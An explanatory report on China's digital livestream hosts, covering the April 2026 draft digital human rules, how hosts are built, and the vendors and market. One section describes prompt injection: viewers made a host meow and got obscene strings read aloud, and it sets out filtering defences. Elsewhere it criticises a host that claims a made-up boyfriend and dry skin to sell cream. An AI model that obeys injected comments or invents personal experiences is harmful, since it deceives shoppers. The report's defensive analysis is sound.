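# China's commercial digital human industry and the draft rules of April 2026

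## What is a commercial digital human, and what does China propose to regulate?

A digital human is a computer-generated figure that looks like a person and can speak, move or hold a conversation on a screen. Either software or an off-screen performer supplies its movement and voice. Chinese companies use digital humans to sell goods on livestreams, appear in advertisements and answer customers' questions. On 3 April 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, published draft rules for digital humans, called the Measures for the Management of Digital Virtual Human Information Services (the draft Measures). It invited public comment until 6 May.

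A digital host is a digital human that presents and sells goods on a livestream. In a typical case, a shopper might open Douyin, the Chinese short-video app, at eleven at night and see what looks like a young woman holding up a lipstick. She gives the shade, the price and the number left in stock, and answers aloud when a viewer types a question about dry lips. Viewers can order through a button under the video. The woman is a digital human that a cosmetics brand has rented from a software company, and the brand can leave the stream running until morning.

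The same kind of figure also appears in recorded advertisements, sometimes posing as a doctor. *AI医生形象带货卖药 责任谁来担* (2026), a 中国妇女网 news report on AI-generated doctors that promote remedies, reports that many of the people in product videos who claim to have tried the goods are AI-generated. Software cannot try a medicated plaster, so a claim to have tried one is false even if the plaster works. A blue book by a national standards institute and the advertising platform Ocean Engine put the Chinese market for AI digital humans at 5.24 billion yuan, according to 格隆汇's *蓝皮书：数字人直播加速普及 AI数字人市场规模达52.4亿元* (2026).

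### Selling by livestream

Livestream e-commerce means selling through live video in which viewers can ask questions and buy without leaving the stream. Much of its persuasive power comes from its fast pace. The reporters 蒋, 赵 and 王 (2026) open *直播带货新规 深圳市场监管权威解读《直播电商监督管理办法》* with a tired viewer on a sofa late at night. The host shouts that the price is the lowest online and only three orders are left, comments race across the screen, a countdown starts, and the viewer buys on impulse. A few days later, the viewer opens the parcel and wonders what the product is for.

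China has separate rules for livestream e-commerce, in force since 1 February 2026. The CAC issued them jointly with the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), which enforces advertising, competition and consumer law. 市场监管总局、国家网信办's *直播电商监督管理办法* (2025) defines livestream e-commerce a little more broadly than everyday usage does, including audio-only streams and the sale of services.

The 69-article livestream rules divide responsibility among the platform, the operator of the livestream "room" (the account behind the broadcast), the presenters, and the agencies that manage presenters. The two regulators define presenters as natural persons, so a digital host cannot be one or bear a presenter's duties. 蒋 and colleagues report that, in the Shenzhen market regulator's view, the room operator that manages or uses the digital host is responsible for what it says.

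### The April 2026 draft

The CAC mainly regulates content and security. Under its separate draft on internet services in general (国家互联网信息办公室, 2026), the CAC coordinates cybersecurity work and enforces the rules on online content, while the telecommunications authority handles market access and the police handle cybercrime. Commerce is largely outside the CAC's remit, so enforcing the draft Measures would take several departments. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) lists the departments for market regulation, public security, healthcare and copyright among those that would support the CAC.

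Marketing was among the CAC's concerns from the start. *Draft rules to regulate digital human services* (Li, 2026) reports that the authorities credited digital humans with giving new momentum to commercial marketing and other sectors, and in the same announcement listed impersonation of public figures, fraud and misleading advertising as reasons to act. The CAC does not propose a ban, and one provision, quoted in Biometric Update's *China’s draft rules on AI ‘virtual humans’ target biometric deepfakes*, encourages the use of digital humans in every field.

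Sources differ on how new the rules would be. An analysis on the CAC's website, quoted by The Express Tribune, presents them as filling a gap in governance. *New Draft Rules for Digital Avatars and Virtual Humans in China*, from the advertising lawyers' alliance GALA, describes the draft as extending existing rules on synthetic media, personal information and online services to another kind of product. For sellers, GALA's description seems more accurate. Chinese law already prohibits false promotion, as GALA points out, and the draft would apply the same prohibition when the promoter is a digital human. The draft's more specific additions concern consent and labelling, and are backed by fines of up to 200,000 yuan.

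The draft is not yet binding. The consultation closed on 6 May, and Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Administrative Measures for Digital Virtual Human Information Services* then listed the CAC as processing the responses. In August, legal commentators were still urging adoption.

### The definition and its edges

The definition sits in the draft's supplementary provisions. The lawyer 黄, in *数字虚拟人新规解读和对零售行业的主要影响及合规建议*, a guide for retailers, reproduces it in Chinese, and an English version appears in CTILS's *Analysis of China’s Draft Administrative Measures for Digital Virtual Human Information Services* (2026). It has five parts. A digital human is a virtual digital figure that:

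- exists in a non-physical world;
- relies on computer graphics, digital image processing, AI or similar techniques;
- moves and speaks under the control of a real person or of computation;
- simulates human appearance; and
- has features such as a voice, behaviour, an ability to interact, or a personality.

The first part of the definition excludes physical robots. The second, third and fifth parts list alternatives, so a figure can qualify even if it uses no AI or cannot answer questions. The fourth part, which has no alternatives, requires the figure to look human, and most of the difficult cases are about whether it does.

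A cloned presenter meets every part of the definition. A supplier records a real presenter's face and voice, and software generates new footage of that person saying things they never said on camera. 黄 writes that the people cloned are usually entertainers, online influencers or a company's own employees. An older overview by 何, 宋 and colleagues, *虚拟数字人系列之一*, gives the example of "Meet GU", a double of the skier Eileen Gu. The real person behind a double is its source person, and the CAC would require that person's separate consent (consent given for this specific use of sensitive personal data) before anyone builds it.

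It is harder to say whether the draft covers cartoon mascots. 黄 treats cartoon figures, mostly original characters that belong to a brand, as one of the standard types of digital human. That fits a drawn shop assistant with a human face and body, as well as Luo Tianyi, a virtual singer with no real-life original, whom 何 and colleagues mention. But a panda mascot that talks and waves has a voice, behaviour and personality without looking human. On the wording alone, its owner has a fair argument that the draft does not apply, and 黄 does not address this point. A silent picture of a character on a jar of cream probably falls outside the draft because it neither speaks nor does anything, although "personality" could be read broadly and 黄 counts posters among the material that brands make with digital humans.

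The draft covers animated figures driven by a live performer through motion capture. The performer wears sensors or faces a camera in a studio, and software transfers their movements, expressions and speech to the figure in real time. CTILS reads the definition as including such figures, and the phrase about control by a real person leaves little room for doubt. 黄 considers interactive 3D figures that have a real person's likeness and are driven by a live performer to carry the highest risk and the most complicated legal requirements.

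A live presenter who uses a heavy beauty filter is also a real person controlling an image that software has altered. Most people would say the viewer is still watching the presenter, and that is probably the right legal answer too, because the draft's definition refers to a virtual figure. But the definition sets no threshold for how much alteration turns a presenter's image into a virtual figure.

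A bot that only talks or only types has no appearance, so it falls outside the definition. Biometric Update blurs this by describing digital virtual humans as AI chatbots and mentioning ChatGPT and Grok, neither of which is a digital human when it answers in plain text. Tang (2026) raises a more serious doubt about voice-only bots, reporting in *Digital Human Information Services Regulated* that the duty to display a "digital human" label reaches interactive services "including voice chat". This most likely means that a figure with a face must keep its label on screen while it chats aloud, since a duty to label digital humans does not change what counts as one. The CAC could settle the question by adding a sentence to the final text.

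Voice and text bots fall outside this draft, but they are still regulated. China's 2023 rules on deep synthesis, the legal term for using AI to generate or alter media, already cover generated text and speech (解, 任 and 周, 2026, *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*). A shop that sold tea through an audio-only livestream with a synthetic voice would therefore have to follow both those rules and the livestream rules. If the shop added an animated human face, the draft Measures would also apply.

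Digital humans and deepfakes used for fraud overlap but are not the same. CGTN explains a deepfake as a convincing alteration that shows someone doing or saying something they did not, so deception is part of the term's meaning. A digital host may be based on a willing person, or on no one. The two overlap when a seller clones a celebrity without permission, or when a fraudster uses a digital human to get past a face or voice check, which the draft would forbid.

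Companion chatbots have their own rules, in force since 15 July 2026. These apply to services that imitate a human personality to provide continuing emotional interaction, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). A digital host that answers questions about lipstick does not do this, but a brand character that chats with the same customer every evening, remembers their troubles and recommends products might well come under both the companion rules and the draft digital human rules. The companion rules prohibit emotional manipulation that leads users into unreasonable decisions, as 郭 (2026) notes in *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行*.

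### Four roles in one livestream

The draft distributes duties according to what each party does. The lipstick stream on Douyin has room for all four roles.

The software company that offers digital hosts for rent is the service provider, because it supplies digital human services to the public. Its product may use another firm's speech synthesis, motion capture or AI model, and that firm is the technical supporter. The cosmetics brand is the service user, because it uses the digital human to make and publish content. Douyin, which shows the stream, is the distribution platform. 黄 also counts the shopping sites JD and Tmall, WeChat's video channels and the lifestyle app Xiaohongshu as distribution platforms.

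"Service user" is the term most likely to mislead. It usually means the brand, not the shopper, who watches and buys but has no part in producing the stream. More than one business can be a service user at the same time. If the brand pays an agency to write the script and run the broadcast, the agency may be one too; 黄 lists distributors, marketing companies and influencer agencies as candidates. Yu Xun, a law professor whom Li quotes, justifies the category on the grounds that AI tools are now so easy to use that ordinary people can make and publish digital humans, so responsibility has to extend beyond the companies that supply the tools.

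Commentators disagree on the number of roles. CTILS counts three, leaving out the distribution platform, while the law professor 陈 (2026) counts four in *构建良性治理生态，促进数字虚拟人技术发展应用*. The practical difference is small, because platforms would share the duty to label digital humans under either count. 陈 also reads the scheme as placing final responsibility on whoever actually controls the figure. In the lipstick stream, that would be the brand, or the agency if it controls the figure.

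A business can also change roles without changing its digital host. Suppose the brand moves the figure from Douyin to its own app to answer customers. CTILS counts businesses that deploy virtual customer service staff as service providers, and 黄 accepts that a retailer can be one. The brand might then have to consider an algorithm filing, which is a registration with the CAC for services able to influence public opinion or mobilise people. The draft requires this filing of providers and technical supporters but not of service users. The move would make less difference to most of the brand's other obligations. CTILS complains that the draft gives the different categories broadly similar obligations, whatever their size or control over the content. A brand that only rents its host would still share duties of content review, data handling and risk response with the company that built it.

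## How is a digital livestream host built and run?

For the lipstick stream, the cosmetics brand supplies footage of a presenter, facts about the lipstick and an offer. The rented software turns these into a face, a voice and a script, then keeps a video feed running while viewers type questions. Most of the production happens before the broadcast and has become cheap. Answering viewers is harder, because the reply has to be correct and the digital host has to start speaking within seconds.

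### Copying the presenter

Production usually starts with a short video of the source person talking to a camera. Baidu (2025) announced in April 2025 that sellers could upload as little as two minutes of video to its livestream platform, Huiboxing, and receive a host ready to go live. Research systems need even less material, and *X-Streamer* (2025), from TikTok's owner ByteDance, starts from a single portrait. *Soul* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) does the same with a Tencent system meant partly for virtual presenters. One picture doesn't show how a person smiles or moves, so the software fills that in with patterns learned from other people. Because any clear photograph will do, it is also much easier to copy someone without asking.

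The vendor then builds a figure that it can animate, either as flat video or as a 3D model. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey of video research, traces the flat method back to programs that keep the recorded footage and redraw only the mouth. Newer programs generate the whole moving portrait from a soundtrack. They use diffusion, which starts from random noise and removes it in steps until a picture emerges. Redrawing only the mouth takes far less computing, but the head and hands still move as they did in the recording.

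When the host is a 3D model, software calculates how its face and body should move, and a graphics program draws the result. This can be very quick. *StreamingTalker* (2025) reports a delay of 25 milliseconds between receiving speech and producing the first frame of facial animation. *Super Star* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a project of ShanghaiTech University and Tencent's LIGHTSPEED studio, also generates matching gestures during the conversation.

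The voice is produced by a separate model. Voice-cloning software takes a sample of the source person's speech, extracts the features that make it recognisable, such as pitch and timbre, and uses them to read out any text. Sellers can also skip cloning and have the figure mouth a recording of a real person. The manual for a livestream tool from the software company Wondershare describes this "audio-driven" mode alongside a text-driven one.

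### Writing the script and performing it

A language model can write the sales script from product information that the seller uploads. *Click-to-Ask* (Yu and Wu, 2026) describes software that turns pictures and text about a product into a structured record, then writes promotional copy intended to comply with the rules.

*Ottilie* (Chen, 2026) describes in unusual detail a digital host designed for Chinese beauty streams. The host has one monologue for each of 12 products. Each monologue is 180 to 240 Chinese characters long and contains a hook, an explanation, guidance and a close. At an ordinary speaking pace, the set lasts about ten minutes, and then the host starts again. Such repetition is a common complaint. Sixth Tone's *How AI Hosts Flooded China's Livestream Platforms* reports that shoppers and merchants found digital hosts too standardised and sometimes nonsensical.

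A bigger system can present for longer without repeating itself. In June 2025 the digital double of Luo Yonghao, a well-known entrepreneur and livestream seller, presented for more than six hours on Baidu's shopping platform. The software drew on a knowledge base of 13,000 items and generated 97,000 words of product description, according to TechNode's *Luo Yonghao's digital avatar draws over 13 million viewers* (2025). That is roughly 270 words a minute, a plausible speaking rate if TechNode is counting Chinese characters.

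Speech synthesis turns the script into audio, and another model fits the lips to it. The lip model needs audio from slightly ahead of the frame it is generating, because a speaker's lips close before a "b" becomes audible. *AvatarForcing* (2026) gives this look-ahead as (L − 1) × B / 25 seconds for a model that works on a window of L blocks, each B frames long, at 25 frames a second. Four blocks of three frames would require 0.36 seconds. The look-ahead adds to the delay in a live reply, but not with a finished script, since the audio already exists.

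Gestures follow the words too. *MediaClaw* (2026) describes software that cuts a script into sentences, picks a stored gesture to suit each one's meaning, generates the clips and joins them. Alibaba Cloud's developer guide, *VAML协议接入指南*, describes finer control. In its example, a pitch for a hair dryer, gestures start at the second, twelfth and seventeenth characters of the script. Luo's broadcast contained more than 8,300 movements, or about one every two to three seconds.

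The software then assembles the scene in layers. In *直播接口必读*, a vendor's manual for programmers, the host and each picture or video clip have a position in pixels and a layer number from 1 to 100, which makes it easy to place a product beside the host.

Putting the product in the host's hand is much harder. *DualCast* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Zhejiang University and the payments company Ant Group, explains that fingers hide part of the package, textures bleed across its edges, and the logo has to keep its shape as the package moves. A model that receives one picture of the product and one of the presenter may also give more weight to one and distort the other. DualCast gives each picture a fixed place in the sequence that the model processes. In training, it counts errors where the product and face overlap six times as heavily as errors in the background.

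DualCast came first or joint first on nine of 11 measures against eight other systems, though some margins were tiny, such as 0.8517 against 0.8498 for the consistency of the presenter's face. Its test videos were only 81 frames long, or a few seconds. That length is useful for an advertisement or a demonstration clip, but a livestream lasts for hours.

Backgrounds are easier to generate and to abuse. The OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Experts and Scenes Used in Chinese Livestream E-Commerce Deceive Consumers* (2026) describes synthetic production scenes that misled buyers about where goods came from.

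Finally, an encoder compresses the picture and sound and sends them to the platform, much as it would send a camera feed. Someone has to add the notice that the presenter is synthetic, which Wondershare's manual lists as a separate step in setting up the stream.

### Answering a viewer's question

A digital host has only one voice, so an answer has to interrupt the script. Chen's system has an "idle" channel that works through the monologues and an "interactive" channel that takes priority when a comment arrives. After replying, the host resumes at the sentence boundary where it stopped. Commercial tools offer similar controls. For example, 酷虎云's *数字人直播api接口* lets a program queue audio or cut off the current clip and move to the next.

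In Chen's system, software first classifies each comment as a question, a doubt, praise or an attack. It then matches keywords in the comment against the product records and gives the matching record to a language model, which writes six candidate replies. A ranking program marks down replies that stray from the product, mention products they should not or repeat what the host has just said. Speech synthesis starts with the first sentence of the top-ranked reply.

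On an Nvidia A100, a powerful data-centre chip, this took an average of 1.585 seconds, including 1.24 seconds to write the six replies. Chen says a reply that takes longer than about two seconds disrupts the session, but does not test how long viewers will wait.

The delay was much longer on the air. Chen's company ran the host on a single cheaper chip to promote its own software in English on the streaming site Twitch. The host replied about ten seconds after a viewer's message, down from 40 in the first test broadcast. To hide the wait, it keeps talking while the model writes, then reads the viewer's message aloud just as the reply is ready. Other hosts have props that could serve the same purpose. The saleswoman for Brother printers in 404 Media's *Chinese Livestreaming 'Virtual Human' Salespeople Are Outselling Their Human Counterparts* keeps checking a phone in her hand, as if to read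 a script or the comments.

*AVTR-1* (2026), a system for live conversations with digital humans, distinguishes response delay from interruption delay, which is how long the figure keeps talking after someone cuts in. Interruption delay is easier to shorten. Chen's host fades out its current sentence over 150 milliseconds, but it can't start the fade until the first sentence of its reply is ready.

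A larger language model may give better answers but take too long. *LiveThinking* (Sun, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Alibaba dealt with this for the digital hosts on Taobao Live, its livestream shopping service. Large reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering, can take tens to hundreds of seconds. Alibaba used one with 670 billion parameters to produce example answers, kept only those that an AI judge rated both correct and helpful, and trained a much smaller model on them. A second round of training rewarded the small model for reasoning more briefly without losing quality. The resulting model uses a thirtieth of the computing power the large one needs, and Alibaba put it into service in July 2025.

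Sun and colleagues report that the small model's answers were 3.3% more correct than the large one's and 21.8% more helpful. The gain in helpfulness is more convincing. Their AI judge matched human ratings of correctness only 83% of the time, so a 3.3% difference could easily come from the judge's errors.

Product retrieval does not prevent every mistake. In one of Alibaba's examples, a viewer asks whether some rice dumplings contain fatty meat. The faulty answer says the gift box at link 8 contains braised pork belly, but that description belongs to the product at link 9. This kind of error is hard for a shopper to spot and could be serious for someone with an allergy.

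In Chen's tests, 86% of replies made no factual claims beyond the product catalogue, the best result of the nine systems compared. Replies that did make such claims were slightly more common when viewers were hostile, because the joking style Chen trained the model to use sometimes led it to make unverified claims.

In one of Chen's success stories, a viewer with dry skin asks for a face cream, and the host replies that it has dry, sensitive skin too, and that its relationship improved after its boyfriend bought it the cream. Chen presents this as a way to build trust. But the host has no skin or boyfriend, so its recommendation rests on the same sort of false experience as the AI-generated patients who claim to have tried a medicated plaster. A more accurate product database would not fix this bigger problem, since the system is designed to produce such stories.

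### When viewers give the orders

A language model receives the seller's instructions and the viewers' comments as text, and it can mistake a comment for an instruction. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Around the time of Luo's broadcast, prompt injection affected several digital hosts on Chinese shopping sites. 404 Media describes one host that was selling spa packages when it read out a comment telling it to behave like a cat, and then began to meow. A viewer might use the same weakness to make a host announce a false discount or insult a competitor.

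Viewers attacked Chen's host on its first night on Twitch. They posted strings that looked meaningless but were obscene when read aloud, and asked the host to repeat phrases many times. Chen ran three of these messages through Twitch's filter on its strictest setting, and it blocked none of them because it checks only the written text.

Chen then added one filter before the language model and another before the loudspeaker, covering everything the host might say, including viewers' names. The system also limits each viewer to one reply every 30 seconds. The filters look for requests to repeat a phrase, so they might well have caught the order to meow, but they are less likely to catch an ordinary-looking sentence that changes the price of a face cream. Checking prices against an approved list outside the language model would be a better defence.

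### Generating the face in real time

Chen's Twitch host is an animated cartoon. A photorealistic host needs new video for every reply, and the software has to produce it at least as fast as viewers watch it.

The models that produce the best-looking video process a whole clip at once and are too slow for a livestream. Real-time models generate short blocks, each based on earlier ones, so a flaw in one block can spread and the face may blur or flicker as the broadcast goes on. *JoyStreamer-Flash* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), from the online retailer JD, reduces this problem by using more steps to remove noise from the early blocks: eight for the first, then seven, six and five for the next three, and four for every block after that.

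The gain in speed makes the picture somewhat worse. JD's larger, slower model generates less than one frame a second, while the real-time version generates 16. The lip synchronisation score falls only slightly, from 5.56 to 5.25, but the face quality score drops from 0.63 to 0.53. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the fast model has trouble rendering fine facial detail.

Alibaba's *Live Avatar* (2025) uses a much larger model and divides the work among five chips. *LLIA* (2025) runs on one gaming graphics card by generating a small picture, and *LeapTalk* (2026) removes the noise in one step.

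| System | Hardware | Frames per second | Delay or length |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Live Avatar* (Alibaba) | Five H100 chips | 45 | First frame after 1.21 s; about 3 s including the network |
| Li and colleagues (JD) | One chip | 16; more than 30 with several chips | No fixed limit on length |
| *X-Streamer* (ByteDance) | Two A100 chips | Real time | Consistent for hours |
| *LLIA* | One RTX 4090D | 45 at 512 × 512 pixels | 0.215 s |
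| *LeapTalk* | One chip | Up to 200 | No fixed limit on length |

These figures are not directly comparable because they come from different tests, and hardware makes a particularly large difference. When JD ran Live Avatar on one chip, it produced only 4.3 frames a second. Still, real-time video of a talking head no longer requires a data centre. If a seller combined Chen's 1.6 seconds for the words with Live Avatar's three seconds for the picture and network, a viewer would wait between four and five seconds. With LLIA's small picture, generating the face would add much less delay.

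A digital host needs lip movements that match its words, as well as speed and a sharp image. *StreamEval* (2026), a comparison of interactive video systems, gives MuseTalk 1.5 more than 95 for picture quality but only 38 for matching sound to image. Another system, Tavus CVI Full, scores 94 on the same measure. MuseTalk's overall score is still close to 80, so a buyer who looked only at that figure could miss a fault that shoppers would notice straight away.

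A host who sells products is also harder to generate than one who only talks. Live Avatar remains stable for more than 10,000 seconds, or nearly three hours, but its methods assume that the person and background hardly change. A host who picks up one product after another would break that assumption.

### What people still do

Staff still have to set the price and the number in stock. Chen's product records contain ingredients, skin types, instructions and a disclaimer, but no field for price or stock. Offers can change during a broadcast, and if the host keeps announcing an expired discount, viewers get false information. The seller has to connect the host to the shop's live data or have someone update the script.

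People also have to check the claims that go into the database. Chen's system includes a glossary that describes 23 ingredients in neutral terms to keep the host from making medical claims, but the glossary's reliability depends on the person who approved it.

A human operator may also need to take over. According to Wondershare's manual, the operator can answer by microphone or by typing. Chen's host ran on Twitch without an operator, but Douyin's guidelines require a human to supervise any AI livestream, according to Sixth Tone. Supervisors may have to deal with technical faults as well as hostile viewers. Chen's captions once ran more than ten seconds ahead of the voice. Before Chen added a 45-second limit, the host could also fall silent indefinitely if the language model stalled.

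Some sellers use people and software in shifts. Alexandre Ouairy, co-founder of the digital host company PLTFRM, says in BroBible's *'Virtual Human' AI Avatars Are Already Outperforming Real Human Salespeople In China* that a person can present for only three or four hours before tiring, so a virtual version takes over while they rest. In Yu and Wu's system, a human presents the show and clicks on a viewer's question, and the software supplies an answer. In their tests on TikTok livestreams, the software recognised the question correctly 91% of the time. This arrangement gives up the savings of an unattended stream, but the presenter can stop a bad answer before anyone hears it.

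### Three designs compared

Sellers can choose among three basic designs. The cheapest plays prepared video in a loop and inserts stored answers when a comment contains certain keywords. A computation-driven host generates new speech and video for each reply in real time. A human-driven avatar speaks a performer's words and copies the performer's movements through motion capture.

| Design | Cost | Realism | Typical failure |
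|---|---|---|---|
| Looped video with inserted answers | Low: little computing once the video exists | Good picture, since much of it can be real footage; weak conversation | Repetition, visible joins, an answer that does not fit the question |
| Real-time computation-driven host | Moderate to high: computing throughout the broadcast | Flexible conversation; fine detail and lip movement vary | Delay, false claims, obeying viewers' instructions, loss of picture |
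| Human-driven avatar | High: a performer's time, equipment and a 3D figure | Natural timing and conversation; the figure usually looks animated | Tracking errors, body parts passing through each other, a tired performer |

The designs overlap in price, and vendors do not always make clear which one they are selling. Sixth Tone reports that a digital host can cost as little as a few thousand yuan. In New Lines' *China's First AI Actor Makes Her Debut*, an employee of one vendor says about $700 would cover making an avatar and using it long term. At that price, a buyer would probably get prepared video, or at best a small real-time model.

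Viewers tend to notice loops over time. In another Sixth Tone report, viewers became suspicious of a Taiwanese pop star who kept tasting food throughout a 15-hour broadcast and whose forearm appeared to be pierced by a table leg. Some speculated that they were watching an AI-generated double, but people in the industry thought it was pre-recorded footage. Loops do have one safety advantage, which is that if comments can only trigger pre-approved answers, viewers cannot make the host say anything else.

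Real-time hosts can be far more convincing. A China Daily reporter who watched Luo's broadcast writes in Asia News Network's *In China, digital humans show future of livestreaming e-commerce* (2025) that the two digital presenters made eye contact, spoke in unison and engaged with viewers. But the technology can fail even for a large company. In November 2025 Baidu tried to show a live conversation with Luo's double at its annual conference, and the screen went black. GMT8 Press' *Baidu's digital person on-site demonstration failed* (2025) reports that staff gave up after several attempts.

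Human-driven avatars avoid most of the problems with answers because a person is listening. But someone has to be paid for every hour on air, which removes the main commercial attraction of a digital host. These avatars make the most sense for special events or for brand characters with their own following.

黄 recommends that retailers test any design before accepting it from the vendor. The tests include frame rate, lip accuracy, response speed, how often parts of the figure pass through each other and how reliably the host stops when someone interrupts. 黄 treats these as legal precautions as well as technical ones, because badly matched lips or a slow reply can affect whether shoppers believe what the host says about a product.

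## Who uses digital humans to sell and advertise, and who supplies them?

Retailers use digital humans mainly for livestreams, marketing material and customer service, according to 黄. Livestreams and marketing material bring in sales. Social media accounts built around a digital character earn money from endorsements, commissions or courses. In each case the digital human replaces a presenter, model or influencer who would charge for their time.

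### Store livestreams

A brand that sells from its own livestream room earns its usual profit on each order but has to pay to run the stream. A handful of orders at three in the morning might cover the cost of a digital host but not a human presenter's wages.

During the Singles' Day sales of November 2026, AI hosts took turns in livestream rooms and filled the night hours, according to *善用AI提效，守住直播带货真实底线* (2026), a commentary in the newspaper 北京青年报. Many small and medium-sized merchants used them, hoping to win viewers quickly. A small shop can also use a digital host to test products. It can put a new face cream on air for a few nights without booking a presenter or a studio, and drop it if nobody buys.

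Big brands use digital hosts too. During the "618" shopping festival in June 2024, JD's digital hosts appeared in more than 5,000 brands' livestream rooms. They broadcast for over 400,000 hours and drew more than 100 million viewers, according to Meta-Guide, an online compilation of industry information. That averages about 80 hours per room and 250 viewers an hour. Well-known brands probably drew most of those viewers, so an ordinary shop broadcasting overnight may have had far fewer.

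Some brands like digital hosts for reasons besides cost. Asia News Network reports that brands see them as free of celebrity scandals and attractive to shoppers who enjoy novelty. Invented hosts do avoid such scandals, but a brand that uses a clone of a celebrity is still exposed to that celebrity's scandals.

Gross merchandise value (GMV), the total value of orders placed, can make a livestream look more profitable than it is because it usually includes orders that customers later cancel or return. 北京青年报 warns that AI-generated product pictures and demonstrations often look better than the goods that arrive. A cheap digital host that leads to many returns may leave the shop with little profit after postage and refunds.

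### Advertising

Digital humans are easier to use in recorded advertisements than in livestreams, because they don't have to answer viewers' questions and staff can correct mistakes before publishing. The advertiser saves on filming and the model's fee, and can make many versions. A skincare brand might generate 20 short videos with different faces and opening lines, pay to show each to a small audience, and spend the rest of its budget on the one that sells best.

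Some digital spokespeople are not based on a real person. In March 2023 the region of Guangxi introduced a lifelike digital tourism ambassador named Liu Sanjie, after a singer in local folk tales. Meta-Guide reports that the state telecoms company China Unicom created her with Baidu's software. Advertisers don't have to pay such figures a fee or renew contracts with them, although the companies that designed them may own the rights.

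A celebrity's likeness costs more but brings an audience. The digital double that Baidu built with Luo Yonghao took 55 million yuan in orders in June 2025. *伪造名人肖像、虚假带货泛滥，电商AI仿冒黑灰产狂飙* (李宇彤, 2026) reports that a seller of fish-oil sweets used an unlicensed AI likeness of the television presenter Li Zimeng in a fraudulent advertisement and took more than 1,000 orders in half a month. The fine was 200,000 yuan. The sweets were ordinary and sold with exaggerated health claims, so Li's likeness probably accounted for many of the sales.

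Digital humans also make it cheaper to produce an advertisement in another language. The advertiser can keep the original footage and replace only the speech and lip movements. Speech-02, a voice model from the Chinese company MiniMax, works in 32 languages, according to Meta-Guide. Most of the remaining cost is in translating the script and checking that its claims are legal in the country where the advertisement will run.

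Digital humans are harder to use abroad in livestreams than in advertisements. Social Media Today reports that TikTok has banned AI-generated voices in shopping livestreams and tells broadcasters to talk to viewers in real time. A Chinese exporter can prepare a translated advertisement for TikTok, but needs a person to present the livestream.

### Social media personas

Some companies create digital characters that attract their own followers. Liu Yexi, a virtual beauty influencer created by Chuangyi Technology, first appeared on Douyin on 31 October 2021 and gained more than a million followers within 24 hours. AYAYI, another virtual influencer, debuted in May 2021 and became a digital brand manager for Alibaba's shopping site Tmall. Meta-Guide describes both characters but does not include their earnings.

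This kind of character earns money much as a human influencer does. Brands pay its owner a fee to feature their products, or a commission on orders that come through its links. The owner keeps the share a human performer would take, but has to pay writers, designers and animators to keep making interesting videos, because even a million followers gained on the first day are worth little if the videos stop.

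Mass-produced accounts are much cheaper. The operator puts the same digital human on many linked accounts, known in China as a "matrix", and collects small commissions from each. If the platform closes one account, the operator can keep selling through the others.

In October 2026 Douyin acted against a group of linked accounts that used an AI figure called "Xiaohai" to sell goods with hard-luck stories. 新京报's *抖音：利用“小海”AI形象卖惨带货相关账号及内容已被处置* (2026) reproduces Douyin's announcement. Between 1 and 22 October, Douyin penalised more than 20,000 accounts and removed over 47,000 videos in a campaign against fake personas. Those totals also cover real people who staged rescues or pretended to be ill, so they don't show how many accounts used digital humans.

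Another way to make money is to teach the method. 北京青年报 reports that courses on selling with AI were on sale online for 9.9 yuan. At that price, a course with 10,000 students would bring in 99,000 yuan, regardless of whether the students made any sales.

Stories of easy money help to sell such courses. In *AI generated content regulation*, Toh recounts a viral anecdote about a couple rumoured to have earned more than 2 million yuan a year from mass-produced AI articles on WeChat. Within days, WeChat had banned accounts connected with the practice. The couple used text, not digital humans, but a student who copied the method with digital characters would also risk losing every account at once.

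### Platforms and specialist vendors

Several of China's biggest technology companies both sell digital humans and run the services where people watch them. Baidu offers Xi Ling for making digital humans and Huiboxing for livestreams. JD has a livestream service, Tencent sells a video-making tool called Zhiying, and ByteDance sells digital hosts through its cloud business, Volcengine. Alibaba develops the language model behind digital hosts on Taobao Live and rents out computing power for rendering 3D figures.

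These companies can afford to sell the software cheaply because a shop that broadcasts for longer may buy more advertising or pay more commission. A specialist vendor has to make its money from the software and services.

According to Baidu's own figures, cited by Meta-Guide, Huiboxing has had more than 100,000 digital hosts since its launch in October 2023, and the cost of starting a livestream has fallen by 80%. The number of hosts does not measure how many shops still use them.

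JD's figures for 2025 are harder to believe. Meta-Guide reports 17 million cumulative views and more than 700 million yuan in GMV, or about 41 yuan per view. Luo's heavily publicized broadcast, which used a celebrity's digital double, brought in about four yuan per view. Either JD counted views and sales over different periods, or one of the numbers is wrong.

No vendor dominates the market. In June 2025 the market research firm IDC ranked Baidu first with a 9.8% share, ahead of Huawei Cloud with 9.7%. Xiaoice had 5.1% and the AI company SenseTime had 4.3%. Xiaoice, which Microsoft spun off in 2020, says it operates more than 300,000 "digital employees", a term that covers service staff and broadcasters as well as hosts.

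Silicon Intelligence, a specialist vendor founded in Nanjing in 2017, ranks first in a narrower category, "digital human agents", with 32.2% of the category's 2024 revenue. It applied to list its shares in Hong Kong on 31 October 2025. The company's own accounts, summarised by Meta-Guide, show that its revenue almost tripled from 223 million yuan in 2022 to 655 million in 2024. It made its first adjusted net profit, 5.29 million yuan, in the first half of 2025.

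But one customer accounted for 64.4% of Silicon Intelligence's revenue in that half-year. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of the service, had fallen from 38.5% in 2022 to 31.6%. Meta-Guide attributes the fall to low prices offered to win large customers, so growth has not given this leading specialist much power to raise prices.

Smaller vendors have done worse. Meta-Guide reports that 60% to 70% of the digital human providers active in 2023 had disappeared by 2024. If a vendor closes, a shop that has paid for a year's subscription could lose its digital host, and the presenter whose face and voice the shop uploaded may have trouble finding out who holds the data.

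The vendors have their own suppliers. Noitom makes motion-capture equipment, and the speech company iFlytek offers more than 60 emotional voices. Many 3D figures depend on two foreign rendering programs, Epic Games' Unreal Engine and Unity.

### Resellers and prices

A reseller buys access to a vendor's software and sells it to shops with set-up, scripts and training. Resellers need very little technology to start. In March 2025 Silicon Intelligence open-sourced HeyGem.ai, a program that clones a person from one second of video and a photograph. A reseller can install it on its own computers and charge shopkeepers for a service they would otherwise need some technical skill to set up.

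This partly explains why prices vary so widely. Meta-Guide gives the following figures, though it doesn't say where most of them come from.

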